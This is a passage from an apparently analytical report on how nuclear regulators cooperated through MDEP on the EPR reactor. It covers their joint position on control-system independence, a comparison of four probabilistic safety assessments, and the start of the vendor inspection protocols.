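The working group avoided the problem by having the regulators talk to each other. ASN could tell STUK about Flamanville directly, without TVO having to disclose confidential information. MDEP counted this among the group's successes and said it gave members a good understanding of progress and problems across all the EPR projects.

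The group also met near the plants, where members could question foreign licensees in person. In June 2018 it met in Bristol and visited Hinkley Point C, and that November it met in Zhuhai before going to Taishan, according to MDEP. In May 2019 it held a joint meeting with the association of EPR owners and operators, where Framatome and the licensees discussed early lessons from running Taishan 1. These meetings with industry let the regulators ask why the EPRs differed between countries.

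The same group reported both free discussion and serious difficulty in sharing information, probably because talking about a design problem was much easier than transferring the documents. A regulator can describe a problem, and how worried it is, without revealing the dimensions or test data that a competitor would want. That description is often enough to tell a colleague what to ask for at home, but not enough to check another country's calculation.

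### Companies in the meeting room

Working groups could also get information by inviting the company to their meetings, usually only for selected parts. Several regulators could then hear the same answer at once and follow it up. Westinghouse gave a presentation to the AP1000 group in July 2012, and the group invited it to every meeting after that. At a meeting in Beijing in September 2014, according to MDEP, the company answered questions about subjects ranging from pipe ruptures to control room noise, and about an error in one of its engineering models.

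Regulators mostly liked this arrangement. In the 2012 survey, 91% of those who rated their dealings with reactor vendors found them at least somewhat effective and useful. Companies wanted more involvement, including a part in drafting the programme's position papers. EPR owners and operators did get to comment on the EPR group's common positions and technical reports.

But regulators talked less openly when a company was present. MDEP warned that industry representatives can "stifle discussion between regulators", though it also called their involvement crucial for some issues. A regulator may not want to admit in front of a vendor that it is unsure about a safety feature or disagrees with a regulator abroad, because the vendor could use the admission in its next application. Inviting the company for only part of a meeting reduces this problem because the regulators can ask their questions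 and then discuss the answers privately. The HPR1000 group worked this way with its vendor and found that it learned things it would not normally have had access to.

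## Agreeing on a safety problem: the EPR's control systems

The EPR regulators had trouble exchanging documents, but they could tell each other which parts of the design worried them, and several had concerns about the control systems at the same time. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators stated publicly that the EPR, as first proposed, broke a basic safety principle. A year later the full working group included this finding in its first common position. It is the programme's best-documented joint finding, and the record is detailed enough to show what the regulators did together and what each did alone.

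### Why control and safety systems must not fail together

A reactor's control systems run the plant in normal conditions, adjusting quantities such as coolant temperature and pressure. Its safety systems act when the plant leaves those conditions, for example by shutting the reactor down. A fault in the control systems can push the plant out of normal conditions. If the same fault also disables the safety systems, the plant has no automatic protection just as an accident begins. The three regulators therefore wrote in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that a safety system should not fail together with the control system whose failure it guards against.

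Two computer systems can fail together if they share hardware or software that contains an error, or if one sends the other wrong or badly timed data. The EPR raised both concerns. Its French version used two digital platforms, according to ASN (2012). Teleperm XS, developed specifically for nuclear plants, handled reactor protection. SPPA-T2000, a conventional industrial system, handled normal operation but also some protection functions in accidents.

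The most detailed criticism is in *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), a letter to EDF and Areva from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then housed Britain's nuclear regulator. The inspectors thought the design was overly complex, with too many links between its two main computer systems. They also objected that systems in lower safety classes could write to those in higher ones, with Class 1 being the highest. British practice normally lets a safety system send data to a lower-class system but not receive any from it.

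Another objection concerned reliability. EDF and Areva assumed that the Teleperm XS protection system would fail once in 100,000 demands and its SPPA-T2000 backup once in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives one failure of both systems in a billion demands, but this is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in every hundred failures of the protection system also disabled the backup, both would fail about once in ten million demands, a hundred times as often as the companies assumed.

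HSE compared the claim with Sizewell B, Britain's newest reactor. The claim for Sizewell B's computerised protection system was one failure in 10,000 demands. For the most frequent faults, the claim for that system and a hardware backup together was one in ten million. EDF and Areva were claiming a combined reliability a hundred times better, from two computer systems that the same company had originally developed. As far as HSE knew, one of them did not meet the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems. HSE also pointed out that nuclear standards and guidance, including that of ASN's own advisers, normally allow no claim better than one in 10,000 for a single computer-based system. More credible figures would have brought the companies' risk estimates close to or above British safety levels.

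### The objections of 2008 and 2009

The EPR group's subgroup on digital control systems began meeting in January 2008. STUK first questioned the design in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* (2009). British inspectors outlined their concerns to the companies at a meeting in Erlangen in January 2009. On 16 April they made them a "regulatory issue", a problem that could prevent the design's approval if unresolved. They wanted a plan by 22 May and a full response by the end of August, although a conceptual solution with a commitment to detailed design would be enough at that stage.

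HSE sent a copy of the letter to ASN and said it intended to share it with its partners in the EPR working group, which it listed as the NRC, STUK and IRSN, the French regulator's technical support organisation. HSE also argued that certain safety features must be "reasonably practicable" because other EPRs included them in their designs. Olkiluoto 3 was to have a hardware backup, and both the Finnish and the American versions had a Class 1 display for operators. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

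On 15 October, ASN wrote to EDF that it could not confirm the safety of the SPPA-T2000 platform. It asked for further justification and told EDF to examine a different design. In the letter, as quoted by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, ASN wrote that the system's complexity made its safety difficult to demonstrate satisfactorily. This criticism stops short of calling the system unsafe, but a company must demonstrate safety to get a licence.

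In their joint statement of 2 November, the three regulators said that their objections were "broadly similar" although the design varied slightly between countries. They reported that Areva and the licensees had already agreed to change the structure of the control systems. Each company would answer to its own regulator, so the solutions would probably be similar but not identical. For instance, companies might back up the safety systems in different ways. The regulators still expected equivalent high levels of safety in every case, but they had not yet reviewed the changes.

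The other members of the group did not sign. World Nuclear News reported that the NRC had made no public statement and was still studying the design, and that China's authorities would probably follow ASN.

### Areva's reply and the national solutions

Areva responded that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety and that it was working with each regulator on adaptations "to meet local standards". According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company promised ASN answers by the end of the year and welcomed what it called the regulators' move towards a global standard for its control systems. Its point about safety was defensible, since the regulators had criticised a proposed design that the company could still change. The reference to local standards was less convincing, because regulators in three countries had just said that the design broke the same principle.

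But the solutions differed by country. In Finland the main change was a separate backup that did not use computers. HSE described it as part of the Olkiluoto design in April 2009, but World Nuclear News still called it an expected change that November. TVO and its suppliers had probably agreed on the backup before they settled the details. STUK told its MDEP colleagues in January 2012 that it was continuing its analysis. It must have been satisfied by February 2019, when it judged that the plant would be safe to operate.

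In Britain, EDF and Areva agreed to install a hardwired backup, and the regulator closed its regulatory issue in November 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue*. AREVA's *I&C* (2010) announced that there were no longer any "showstoppers". The regulator had been more cautious, saying that the companies had dealt with most of the key actions and downgrading the rest to a "Regulatory Observation", as Energia.gr's *UK nuclear body closes regulatory issue on EPR reactor* reported. The remaining work soon became a formal issue again, ONR's *Issues Arising from RI02*. The British review of the control systems was still unfinished in September 2012.

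According to ONR, the companies had met its main concerns by lowering their reliability claims for the computer-based systems, adding a non-computerised Class 2 safety system, and making network communication from the protection system one-way. These changes dealt with most of HSE's 2009 objections, including those to the reliability calculations.

France accepted a different solution. EDF kept SPPA-T2000 but duplicated some of its protection functions on Teleperm XS, so that the plant could cope if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents. IRSN analysed the change, ASN's advisory committee gave its opinion in June 2011, and ASN lifted its reservations on 16 April 2012. ASN still had to analyse the detailed design before Flamanville 3 could start up.

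These solutions protect against somewhat different failures. A backup without computers should still work if a software error disables both digital platforms. The French modification, as ASN describes it, deals with the loss of SPPA-T2000 by relying more on another computer platform. MDEP's *2010 Annual Report* (2011) says that every EPR had a backup system by then, some to address the risk of a shared failure in the main safety systems and others to make up for weak evidence that a particular system was good enough for its job.

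### How much the joint statement added

The problem was known when the regulators published the statement, and the companies had already promised changes. STUK had raised queries eleven months earlier, HSE had explained its objections at length in April, and ASN had written to EDF in October.

The joint statement probably helped mainly by putting pressure on Areva. World Nuclear News called it an unusual public statement and reported that Areva had come under pressure. It is harder for a vendor to suggest that a regulator is too strict or has misunderstood the design when three experienced regulators make the same criticism, two of them already overseeing construction. MDEP's *Phase 1 Summary Report* argues more generally that a shared position makes national regulators more credible and gives them more leverage for safety improvements, but it does not measure the effect.

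The statement did much less to align the reviews. When ASN presented its conclusions to an MDEP meeting in January 2012, the American, British and Finnish regulators said they would continue their own technical analysis. I-Nuclear's *EDF, Areva overhaul UK EPR design review efforts to meet end-year deadline* (2012) quotes an ONR spokeswoman, who explained that September why Britain still had an open issue after France had closed its own. She said the control systems of the various EPRs looked alike but had "real differences", so regulators did not all face the same problems.

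The private exchanges before the statement may have mattered more. HSE could point to the Finnish backup and the American display six months before the regulators' joint announcement. Some members of the subgroup also joined a STUK-led inspection of how a supplier to Olkiluoto 3 designed its digital control systems, which gave them direct experience of the EPR project that was furthest along.

But it is hard to say what each regulator would have done alone. Britain already had a hardware backup at Sizewell B and would quite likely have asked for one anyway. ASN received HSE's letter six months before writing its own, but it also had advice from IRSN and its standing committee of experts. Because the regulators had been exchanging information since January 2008, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reviews would have been. It is still stronger evidence than a single review,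 since HSE and ASN each made a case under its own standards.

### How regulators write a common position

The November statement came from three regulators rather than the programme, so a common position needed wording that the Canadian, Chinese and American members could also accept. The subgroup met five times before publishing MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2010), which extended the statement to other parts of the control systems.

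By then MDEP had simplified the procedure for positions on a single reactor. According to MDEP's 2010 annual report, these needed only the working group's agreement, because regulators wanted them quickly and the members reviewing the design were already responsible for the conclusions. Generic positions took longer because the Steering Technical Committee still had to endorse them and the NEA then posted them online for outside comment. The World Nuclear Association reported that members of its CORDEL group valued the chance to comment on MDEP's position papers before publication. Since 2022 a new Management Board has approved both kinds of position, under MDEP's *Terms of Reference* (2022).

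Neither kind of common position binds a regulator. A design-specific position is also provisional, since NEA's *Common positions* defines it as a view that members share "at a given time in the licensing review process". It can express either satisfaction or concern about part of a design. The common position on the EPR's control systems explained and supported regulators' demands, but the systems changed because regulators used their powers over their own applicants. The British backup, for example, resulted from HSE's regulatory issue.

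The cover page of the second version, MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020), lists the regulators of China, Finland, France, Sweden and Britain as supporting the document and India's as having no objection. It lists none as disagreeing. Canada and the United States had contributed to some of the positions before they left the group. Sweden's regulator is listed as a supporter although it had left in 2019, presumably because members agreed on the text before then.

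"No objection" seems to have been the natural choice for a regulator that had not done its own review. India was still considering sites for its EPRs and had not begun to assess the design, so it had little basis for endorsing technical conclusions. India and Sweden chose the same category for MDEP's *Common Position on IRWST pH Control in Accident Conditions* (2015), which deals with the acidity of the water in a large tank inside the containment building. The five regulators that had discussed the subject supported the paper, and "no objection" allowed India and Sweden to let it be published without claiming to have checked it.

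The most important of the eight positions in the 2020 version concerns independence. The regulators agreed that parts of the original design had not shown adequate independence in how computers exchanged data, and that some parts broke the principle. They expected the designer to prove that neither a hardware failure nor a subtle timing error could pass along a data link and disable a safety function. Another position extends this principle to the rest of the plant. In a few cases, a lower-class control system ran the heating or ventilation for higher-class equipment, so its failure could have affected that equipment even without a data link between them. The regulators asked for design changes and thorough engineering analysis.

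Other positions report that no regulator had found a significant problem with Teleperm XS or with the application software it had reviewed. But the regulators had examined them "to various levels of detail", and Britain had not yet been able to review the software. The significance of their agreement therefore depends on how closely each regulator had looked. Neither version names SPPA-T2000, the platform that ASN had refused to accept in 2009. The omission may reflect differing views of what digital platforms could safely do, which the regulators listed among the reasons why EPRs varied.

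The subgroup found hardly any standards for judging whether a control system was simple enough, or for small digital devices built into equipment such as circuit breakers and diesel generators. It passed both subjects to the programme's digital systems group, which published generic positions on them in 2013 and 2014.

The subgroup also became more cautious about backups. In 2010 it called them an effective way to strengthen the design. Ten years later it added the condition that they must not make the control systems or their maintenance too complex. Experience had shown that faults affecting several safety systems at once came mainly from mistakes in maintenance or calibration, not from design errors. An extra system needs more maintenance, which creates more chances for such mistakes.

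### Why the "standard" EPR was not standard

The regulators at first thought they were reviewing one standard EPR, but when they compared notes, they found that the control systems differed between Finland, France, Britain, China and the United States. The main differences were in the backup systems, the safety classes, the modules that determine which command takes priority, and the safety functions that designers assigned to digital platforms.

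The common position gives three causes of the variation: regulators had different expectations, particularly about backups and safety classes; customers had different preferences; and the company in charge of the overall control-system design, which was not always Areva, made its own choices. Regulators were therefore responsible for only part of the variation, though complaints about national design changes tend to blame them for all of it.

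A disagreement about classes could change the plant, as HSE's letter shows. British inspectors agreed with EDF and Areva on the importance of only two of the eight systems they compared, and thought the companies had generally rated the others a category too low. One of these was the main screen-based system for monitoring and controlling the reactor. The companies gave it their lowest safety category because operators could switch to a better-qualified backup if it failed. HSE thought equipment in everyday use should itself meet the higher standard, so that safety would not depend on operators switching successfully in an emergency. Both approaches provide qualified equipment, but the British one requires more of the everyday system and probably costs more.

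The regulators' ambitions for standardisation shrank over the decade. The first position in their 2010 document was a promise to coordinate decisions, as far as possible, to support a standard design for the control systems, and the document listed support for standardisation among its purposes. The 2020 version omits both. In it, the regulators say only that they communicated, where possible, to identify the causes of the differences. By then the Finnish, French and Chinese systems were largely fixed, and making them more uniform would have meant altering finished plants. A commitment to coordinate is most useful before each country has approved its own solution, but the regulators discovered the differences only after their reviews had begun.

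### Where agreement was easier, and where it failed

All seven regulators then in the EPR group supported MDEP's *Common Position Addressing Fukushima Daiichi-Related Issues* (2015). The March 2011 accident at the Japanese plant had shown that an earthquake and tsunami could disable safety equipment in several reactors at once. The group reviewed what this meant for the EPR under five headings: external hazards, the reliability of safety functions, core-melt accidents, spent fuel pools and emergency preparedness.

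Most of an EPR's safety functions need electricity. For backup, the plant has four emergency diesel generators and two more of a different type. The regulators that had completed this part of their reviews found that after a few hours without power and cooling, the plant could reach a "cliff edge", where a slightly worse event has far worse consequences. The paper suggests larger reserves of fuel and lubricating oil, mobile generators and portable means of pumping in water. It also notes that companies had proposed safety improvements that needed further design work and analysis before final approval.

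The wording made this paper easier to support than the one on control systems. The group called its approaches "preliminary" because some members had not finished their reviews, and it attributed several findings only to the regulators that had made them. India and Sweden could therefore support the paper without claiming to have assessed the design. Most of the recommendations also let each country choose its equipment, partly because the right protection depends on the site. A plant in a desert needs less flood protection than one on a coast with a history of tsunamis, but it may need more protection from sandstorms and extreme heat.

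By contrast, the control-system paper found that a particular design did not meet a particular principle. This gave a regulator a definite problem to raise with its applicant, whereas the Fukushima paper gave it a list of matters to consider. The Fukushima paper's general approach was easier to repeat for other reactors. The programme eventually published one generic position on Fukushima and six for individual designs.

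Sometimes the members could agree only on a very general common position, or on none at all. In its closure report for the EPR group, MDEP blamed differences between national regulatory systems and said that the group instead wrote technical reports on the reasons for disagreement. The empty space for dissenters on the cover page is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, since regulators could leave out a subject they disagreed on or settle for vaguer wording.

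The group's report on source terms seems to be one such case. A source term is an estimate of the radioactive material present or released, in this case the amount in the water that cools the core. Designers use it to decide how much shielding the plant needs and which rooms staff may enter, and to estimate the dose an accident could cause. The countries used different estimates for the same reactor. MDEP found that the differences came from historical practice, the operating data available to each country and the methods of calculation, and had little to do with the design. A regulator could use the report to understand why a foreign estimate differed from its own, but it still had to decide which estimate to accept.

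MDEP published 39 common positions and 43 technical reports between 2006 and 2021. It credits the EPR group with eight of the positions and seven of the reports, although one of those positions is a generic paper on first-plant tests. The AP1000 group produced three positions and six reports, and the APR1400 group produced four positions and eight reports. A third of all the positions were generic papers by the digital systems group.

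## Comparing risk calculations for the same reactor

When the EPR regulators compared estimates of the radioactivity in the reactor's cooling water, they found that national calculation practices affected the results more than the design did. They had the same problem on a larger scale when they compared calculations of how often an EPR would have a serious accident. The overall results for four versions of the reactor were similar, but the estimates used to calculate them differed a good deal.

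### How the calculation works

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) starts with a list of initiating events, such as a broken pipe or a power cut, that disturb the reactor and call on its safety systems. For each event, analysts estimate how often it happens and how likely it is to end in damage to the reactor's fuel. Multiplying the two gives that event's contribution, and adding up the contributions gives the core damage frequency:

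core damage frequency = (f₁ × p₁) + (f₂ × p₂) + (f₃ × p₃) + …

Here f is the yearly frequency of an initiating event, and p is the probability that the event leads to core damage. If an event happens once in 1,000 years and one in 10,000 such events damages the core, it adds one core damage accident in ten million years.

Core damage is too rare for anyone to measure p directly, so analysts work it out with event trees. An event tree follows an accident step by step and branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. Suppose a medium-sized hole opens in the pipes that carry cooling water through the reactor. An EPR runs at about 155 bar, which is too high for its emergency pumps to force water in. The main steps are roughly as follows:

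- The steam generators release steam, which cools the reactor and lowers its pressure.
- Below 97 bar, medium-pressure pumps can inject water. For the smaller breaks in this group, one working pump is usually enough.
- If none of these pumps works, operators can open steam valves to cool the reactor faster. Tanks of pressurised water and then low-pressure pumps, which work below 20 bar, can take over.
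- Another system has to cool the water that the pumps recirculate.

Each path through the event tree ends with either a safe core or a damaged one. To find the probability of each branch, analysts use fault trees, which break a system's failure down into causes such as a stuck valve, a dead motor or a pump out of service for maintenance. They also estimate human error. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), their safety report for the British EPR, puts the chance that operators fail to start the fast cooling within 30 minutes at 4.3%. Analysts must also allow for common cause failures, in which one fault disables several similar machines at once. The British assessment needed 168 event trees to estimate core damage alone, according to ONR's *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment* (2011).

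This part of the work is a Level 1 PSA. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape from the plant, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people outside it.

### The four assessments

MDEP's *Limited Comparison of EPR™ Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2017) compares risk calculations for Olkiluoto 3, Flamanville 3, the generic British design and the American design. The Finnish, British and American regulators did the work with France's IRSN. China's regulator also took part, and the group later added Taishan when it compared control systems, ventilation and the cooling of spent fuel.

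*Insights from PSA Comparison in Evaluation of EPR Designs* (Julin, Lehto and colleagues, 2014) presented earlier results at a conference. According to the slides, the specialists' subgroup began in 2008 and started the comparison in 2012. The comparison used documents from 2010 for Olkiluoto and Flamanville, 2011 for Britain and 2013 for the United States. When the final report came out in November 2017, most of the work was several years old, and MDEP warned that it did not reflect recent changes to the designs or the calculations.

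A full comparison would have taken too much labour, so the regulators limited it to Level 1 PSAs for a reactor at full power and examined four initiating events:

- In a medium loss of coolant, water escapes through a hole in the reactor's cooling circuit.
- In a loss of off-site power, both the main and the auxiliary grid connections fail.
- In a steam generator tube rupture, reactor water leaks into the steam circuit, from which it can escape outside the containment building.
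- In a loss of the cooling chain, the plant partly or completely loses the systems that carry heat from its safety equipment to the sea or another heat sink.

The regulators chose events that together test many of the plant's safety functions, rather than those with the most divergent results. They had learned from earlier comparisons in France and Finland that two similar figures can be based on very different assumptions.

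The four PSAs were also related. The EPR's designers finished a first version in 1999, and the early Finnish and French PSAs built on it. The American analysts used the Finnish PSA of 2004, and the British PSA drew at least partly on the other three. The four then developed largely separately, but a mistake in the 1999 version could have remained in all of them.

### Similar totals from different accidents

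The frequencies are so low that they are easier to state per billion years of reactor operation. The table gives MDEP's results for core damage.

| Core damage accidents per billion reactor-years | Flamanville 3 | Olkiluoto 3 | UK EPR | U.S. EPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of off-site power | 140 | 133 | 148 | 123 |
| Medium loss of coolant | 36 | 31 | 9.2 | 0.9 or 8.6 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 11 | 22 | 4.2 | 26 |
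| Loss of the cooling chain | 88 | 19 | 120 | 36 |
| All internal events, including others | 480 | 480 | 530 | 290 |

The highest total is less than twice the lowest. A total of 480 is 4.8E-7 a year in engineers' notation, or about one accident every two million years.

Finland's regulator, STUK, required a core damage frequency below 1E-5 a year, which is 10,000 on the table's scale, and a frequency of large radioactive releases below 5E-7 a year, or 500. If a design exceeded either limit, the company had to change it. Olkiluoto's total is about a twentieth of the core damage limit, but that limit applies to a full assessment that includes shutdown periods, fires, floods, extreme weather and earthquakes, whereas the table covers only faults inside the plant and the loss of its grid connection. The table cannot be checked against the limit for large releases, because the regulators did not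 compare Level 2 results.

The British figures vary substantially with the events and operating states included. EDF and AREVA calculated a frequency of 461 per billion years for internal events at power and in hot shutdown. Adding deeper shutdown, fires, floods and the loss of the sea as a heat sink raised it to 708, which still excluded earthquakes. MDEP's comparison was meant to cover only power operation, but the British total in its table matches the companies' figure of 531 for internal events in all operating states, so it probably includes shutdown periods. MDEP did note that one British entry included some shutdown risk.

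National goals also differed. The American goal for core damage was 1E-4 a year, ten times the Finnish limit. ONR used numerical targets only as a guide, so a British applicant could meet them all and still have to justify leaving out a reasonably practicable improvement.

Flamanville and Olkiluoto had the same total, but this was partly a coincidence. A quarter of Olkiluoto's total came from faults during a planned shutdown, mostly control system failures, which no other PSA treated as a separate event. A fifth of Flamanville's total came from accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down when it should. The Finnish analysts counted these accidents under other headings, and their figure was less than a fifth of the French one.

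The same thing happened within the table's row for loss of off-site power, where France and Finland had almost identical figures. In the French PSA, nearly three-quarters of this risk came from long power cuts of up to 24 hours, while in the Finnish one, more than four-fifths came from cuts of about two hours. A utility using the French results would worry more about keeping its diesel generators running for a day, while one using the Finnish results would worry more about getting through the first few hours.

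### A worked example: the medium loss of coolant

The figures for a medium loss of coolant are detailed enough to show where the disagreement comes from. Analysts group breaks by the area of the hole, since a bigger hole lowers the pressure faster and requires different equipment. The table gives MDEP's two inputs for each group and their product.

| Version | Area of hole (cm²) | Breaks per million years | Chance of core damage | Core damage per billion years |
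|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamanville 3 | 20–45 | 51 | 0.0039% | 2.0 |
| Flamanville 3 | 45–120 | 51 | 0.065% | 33 |
| Olkiluoto 3 | 20–100 | 150 | 0.021% | 31 |
| UK EPR | 45–100 | 8 | 0.040% | 3.2 |
| UK EPR | 100–180 | 8 | 0.075% | 6.0 |
| U.S. EPR | 45–180 | 14.4 | 0.060% | 8.6 |

For the smaller British breaks, 8 per million years times 0.040% is 3.2 per billion years. Adding the larger breaks gives 9.2 per billion years, less than a third of the Finnish result.

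This gap comes from how often the pipes were expected to break. The chance of core damage after a break does not explain it, because that was higher in Britain than in Finland. If the Finnish analysts had used the British total of 16 breaks per million years, their result would have fallen from 31 to about 3.4, or from more than three times the British figure to just over a third of it.

That substitution is rough, because the Finnish group includes smaller holes, which are more common. But the grouping cannot explain all of the difference between the estimates. The French analysts expected 51 breaks per million years between 45 and about 120 cm², while the British expected only 16 across a wider range that includes all of those sizes.

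According to MDEP, the British and American frequencies came from *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008), an NRC study in which experts estimated how often breaks of different sizes would occur. ONR, however, had named a related American compilation from 2007 as the British source. The French and Finnish PSAs relied on French and German studies respectively.

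MDEP could not say which data were most representative. It ruled out design as the reason for the gap, because pipe-failure statistics are too coarse to reflect small differences between EPRs, and it saw no good reason for the versions to use inconsistent frequencies. The licensee or vendor chose the data in some cases, and the regulator chose them in others. A reactor could therefore look several times safer against this accident only because its analysts had used different statistics.

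The two American figures in the first table probably differ for another reason. MDEP gives 0.9 in its overview and 8.6 in its detailed section, without explaining why. The higher figure matches the inputs in the second table. It comes from a version of the PSA in which all four steam generators had to help cool the reactor, so the failure of a single steam valve could matter. Such failures, combined with an operator's error, made up about three-quarters of the risk from the leading failure combinations. The American analysts later decided that one steam generator was enough, which may well explain the lower figure.

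A medium loss of coolant makes up only a small part of the total risk. Using the British break frequency would cut Olkiluoto's calculated total risk by about 6%. The disagreement matters more when deciding how to make the plant safer. In the British PSA, common cause failures of the medium-pressure pumps contributed to about 80% of the risk from these breaks, which suggests using better or more varied pumps. In the American PSA, 82% of that risk involved operators failing to start an emergency method of cooling, which suggests improving training and procedures.

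### Why the results differed

Some of the differences between the reactors were real differences in design. Olkiluoto had a gas turbine as an extra source of electricity, and the Finnish and British versions had the non-computerized backups for the control system that resulted from the earlier dispute. If a steam generator tube ruptured at Olkiluoto, sensors that detected radioactivity in the steam would shut down the reactor automatically, and the plant would isolate the damaged steam generator within ten minutes. In the other versions, operators would usually finish isolating it after about an hour.

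A safer feature does not always give a lower calculated risk, though. Olkiluoto's core damage frequency for the rupture of a single tube was twice Flamanville's because the Finnish analysts expected six ruptures per thousand years and the French about one. Once a tube had ruptured, core damage was only a third as likely at Olkiluoto, which fits with its faster isolation. Regulators who compared only the final figures would have missed this possible benefit of the Finnish design.

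The PSAs used different failure rates for components and people, as well as different frequencies for pipe breaks and tube ruptures. For a medium loss of coolant, the American analysts put the probability of the relevant operator errors at no more than a tenth of the British and Finnish estimates. Estimates of software failure also varied. Analysts had too few failures to count, so they relied largely on judgement, and MDEP found that the differences in their figures did not clearly correspond to differences in the control systems.

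**Modelling choices.** Analysts with the same design and data can still get different results because they simplify the plant differently. For a two-hour power cut, for example, the Finnish analysts assumed the main diesel generators would have to run for 24 hours, the Americans 12 and the British two. A diesel is more likely to fail the longer it has to run, so the Finnish assumption probably helps explain why short power cuts dominated Olkiluoto's result, though MDEP said the effect was difficult to assess.

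The PSAs also differed in how long operators had to start fast cooling after a medium-sized break, which was 15 minutes in the British PSA and 30 in the American one. The French analysts thought 15 minutes was too short for breaks above 45 cm² and assumed that operators would not start fast cooling in time. These limits depend on computer simulations of heat and water flow, and the companies had used different programs and chosen different breaks as typical.

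The PSAs also differed on ventilation. The Finnish and American ones allowed for electrical equipment failing when its room gets too hot, but the French and British ones did not. ONR reported the companies' estimate, based on Flamanville, that including ventilation would raise core damage frequency by up to 6%. The effect appeared much stronger in the American PSA, although ONR thought its assumptions about heat might be too harsh for Britain. The American analysts had found the problem serious enough that the designers gave the U.S. EPR larger chillers and moved some heat-producing equipment to other rooms.

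The PSAs described reactors at different stages of design. TVO and its suppliers had made hundreds of changes to Olkiluoto since 2005 and had not yet settled the details of its control systems. The British PSA covered a generic plant without a site. When the licensee adapted it to Hinkley Point C, the total rose from 530 to 620 per billion years, according to Julin and colleagues. The contribution from losing off-site power doubled to 297. The update included power-cut frequencies specific to the site, which may explain the doubling, although ONR had described the generic frequencies as conservative.

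An unfinished PSA is also more likely to contain mistakes. The first British figure for the rupture of a single tube was 0.22 per billion years, about a hundredth of the Finnish and American figures. A correction to the model raised it to 6.2. In the Finnish PSA, core damage was less likely after two tubes ruptured than after one. This seems implausible, and the result was still under review during the operating licence assessment. It is not clear whether the comparison revealed either problem, but an outlier is much easier to notice beside three other results.

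These causes overlap. For the cooling chain, for instance, the British PSA had seven groups of initiating events and the Finnish PSA had one. The Finnish analysts had also started with seven, but dropped six as the design became more detailed and their model more realistic, so their modelling choice depended on the maturity of the design.

### How far to trust the agreement

MDEP concluded that the agreement on total risk and its main causes gave "reasonable confidence" in the PSAs. That conclusion seems fair if it means the PSAs are free of gross errors. If one team had left out an important safety system or misplaced a decimal point in a major figure, its result would probably have stood out.

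The agreement is weaker evidence that the true risk is close to 500 per billion years, because the PSAs had a common origin and shared some assumptions. All four allowed for a single fault disabling the four main diesel generators, or the two backup generators of a different type, but none allowed for a single fault disabling all six. Losing all six was one of the leading routes to core damage in every PSA. If something such as contaminated fuel could stop both types, all four results would be too low, and comparing them would not reveal the error. MDEP recognised that leaving out such a fault needed a strong justification.

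The totals do not rank the reactors by safety. The American design had the lowest total, but the NRC had completed only three of the six phases of its review when Areva asked it to stop. A difference of less than a factor of two between totals also means little, because estimates of how often one type of pipe break occurs can vary tenfold between sources. The comparison left out earthquakes and floods, so it could not show how well an EPR would withstand an accident like Fukushima.

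The comparison was more useful for finding assumptions that a regulator should question. A PSA may be accurate enough overall but still mislead people who use it to plan maintenance or set operating rules. For example, ONR noted that the British analysts had assumed every loss of coolant happened in the same one of the reactor's four cooling loops. This simplified the calculation without invalidating the total, but it could make equipment on that loop look more important than identical equipment on the others.

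### What regulators used and what they could not compare

Exchanges about PSAs affected the British review before the comparison began. STUK warned its partners about possible errors in a Level 2 PSA. ONR thought the British PSA was unlikely to contain them, because it was newer and came from a different source, but commissioned a check anyway. The NRC also shared the questions it had put to Areva and the company's answers. These were less useful, because ONR found that the American and British PSAs differed so much, from accident sequences to component failure rates, that it could not apply the American findings directly.

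The regulators often lacked the information to settle a disagreement. They did not review the simulations of heat and water flow behind the PSAs, although these explained many of the differences. They could not explain the differences in component failure rates and human error, or compare the most important accident sequences for a loss of the cooling chain. Details of the American control and ventilation systems were unavailable. MDEP left out the British frequencies for tube ruptures because they were commercially sensitive, but readers can calculate them by dividing two other figures in the same report. The result for a single tube is about one rupture in 1,000 years, almost the same as in France.

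A thorough comparison would have required nearly all the documents and computer models behind each probabilistic safety assessment, and confidentiality ruled that out. In 2014 Julin and colleagues reported that the vendors had promised more information, and in October 2015 the vendors gave presentations on control systems, ventilation and fuel pools. The presentations informed the sections that include Taishan, where the hot climate makes chilled water more important than at the European plants. The regulators also met jointly with the control-system and severe-accident subgroups, and all the participants found the meetings useful.

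MDEP generally lacked the information to judge which approach was best, so it recommended no standard method. It advised reviewing the parts of the PSAs where the differences could matter most: control systems; ventilation; leaks from the seals of the main coolant pumps; the frequencies of pipe breaks, component failures and human errors; the supporting simulations; and the treatment of common cause failures. It also suggested further comparisons of control systems and human error, which regulators could make at a general level without disclosing confidential data.

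## Sharing factory inspections and first-plant tests

A risk calculation assumes that a reactor's parts match their specifications. Regulators check this in the factories that make the parts and, later, through tests at the finished plant. Other countries can often use the results, because one factory may supply reactors in several countries and later plants of a design should behave much like the first. MDEP's inspection group worked on factory inspections, and in 2016 MDEP published conditions under which a later plant could rely on tests done at the first.

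### Ways to share an inspection

The working group wanted regulators to make as much use as possible of one another's inspections of vendors, meaning any suppliers of nuclear components. Inspectors mainly examine quality assurance, the procedures a manufacturer uses to ensure, and be able to prove later, that each part meets its specification. The group first surveyed its members' rules on the subject, and the members then observed one another's inspections.

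The group's first protocol, MDEP's *Witnessed and Joint Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2011), covered witnessed and joint inspections. MDEP's *Witnessed, Joint, and Multinational Vendor Inspection Protocol* (2014) added multinational inspections. The first three rows of the table follow the definitions in the 2020 protocol of the same name.

| Arrangement | What foreign regulators do | Whose rules apply | Who follows up findings |
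|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed inspection | Watch, take notes and attend meetings | The lead regulator's | The lead regulator |
| Joint inspection | One other regulator's inspectors work in the team | The lead regulator's | The lead regulator |
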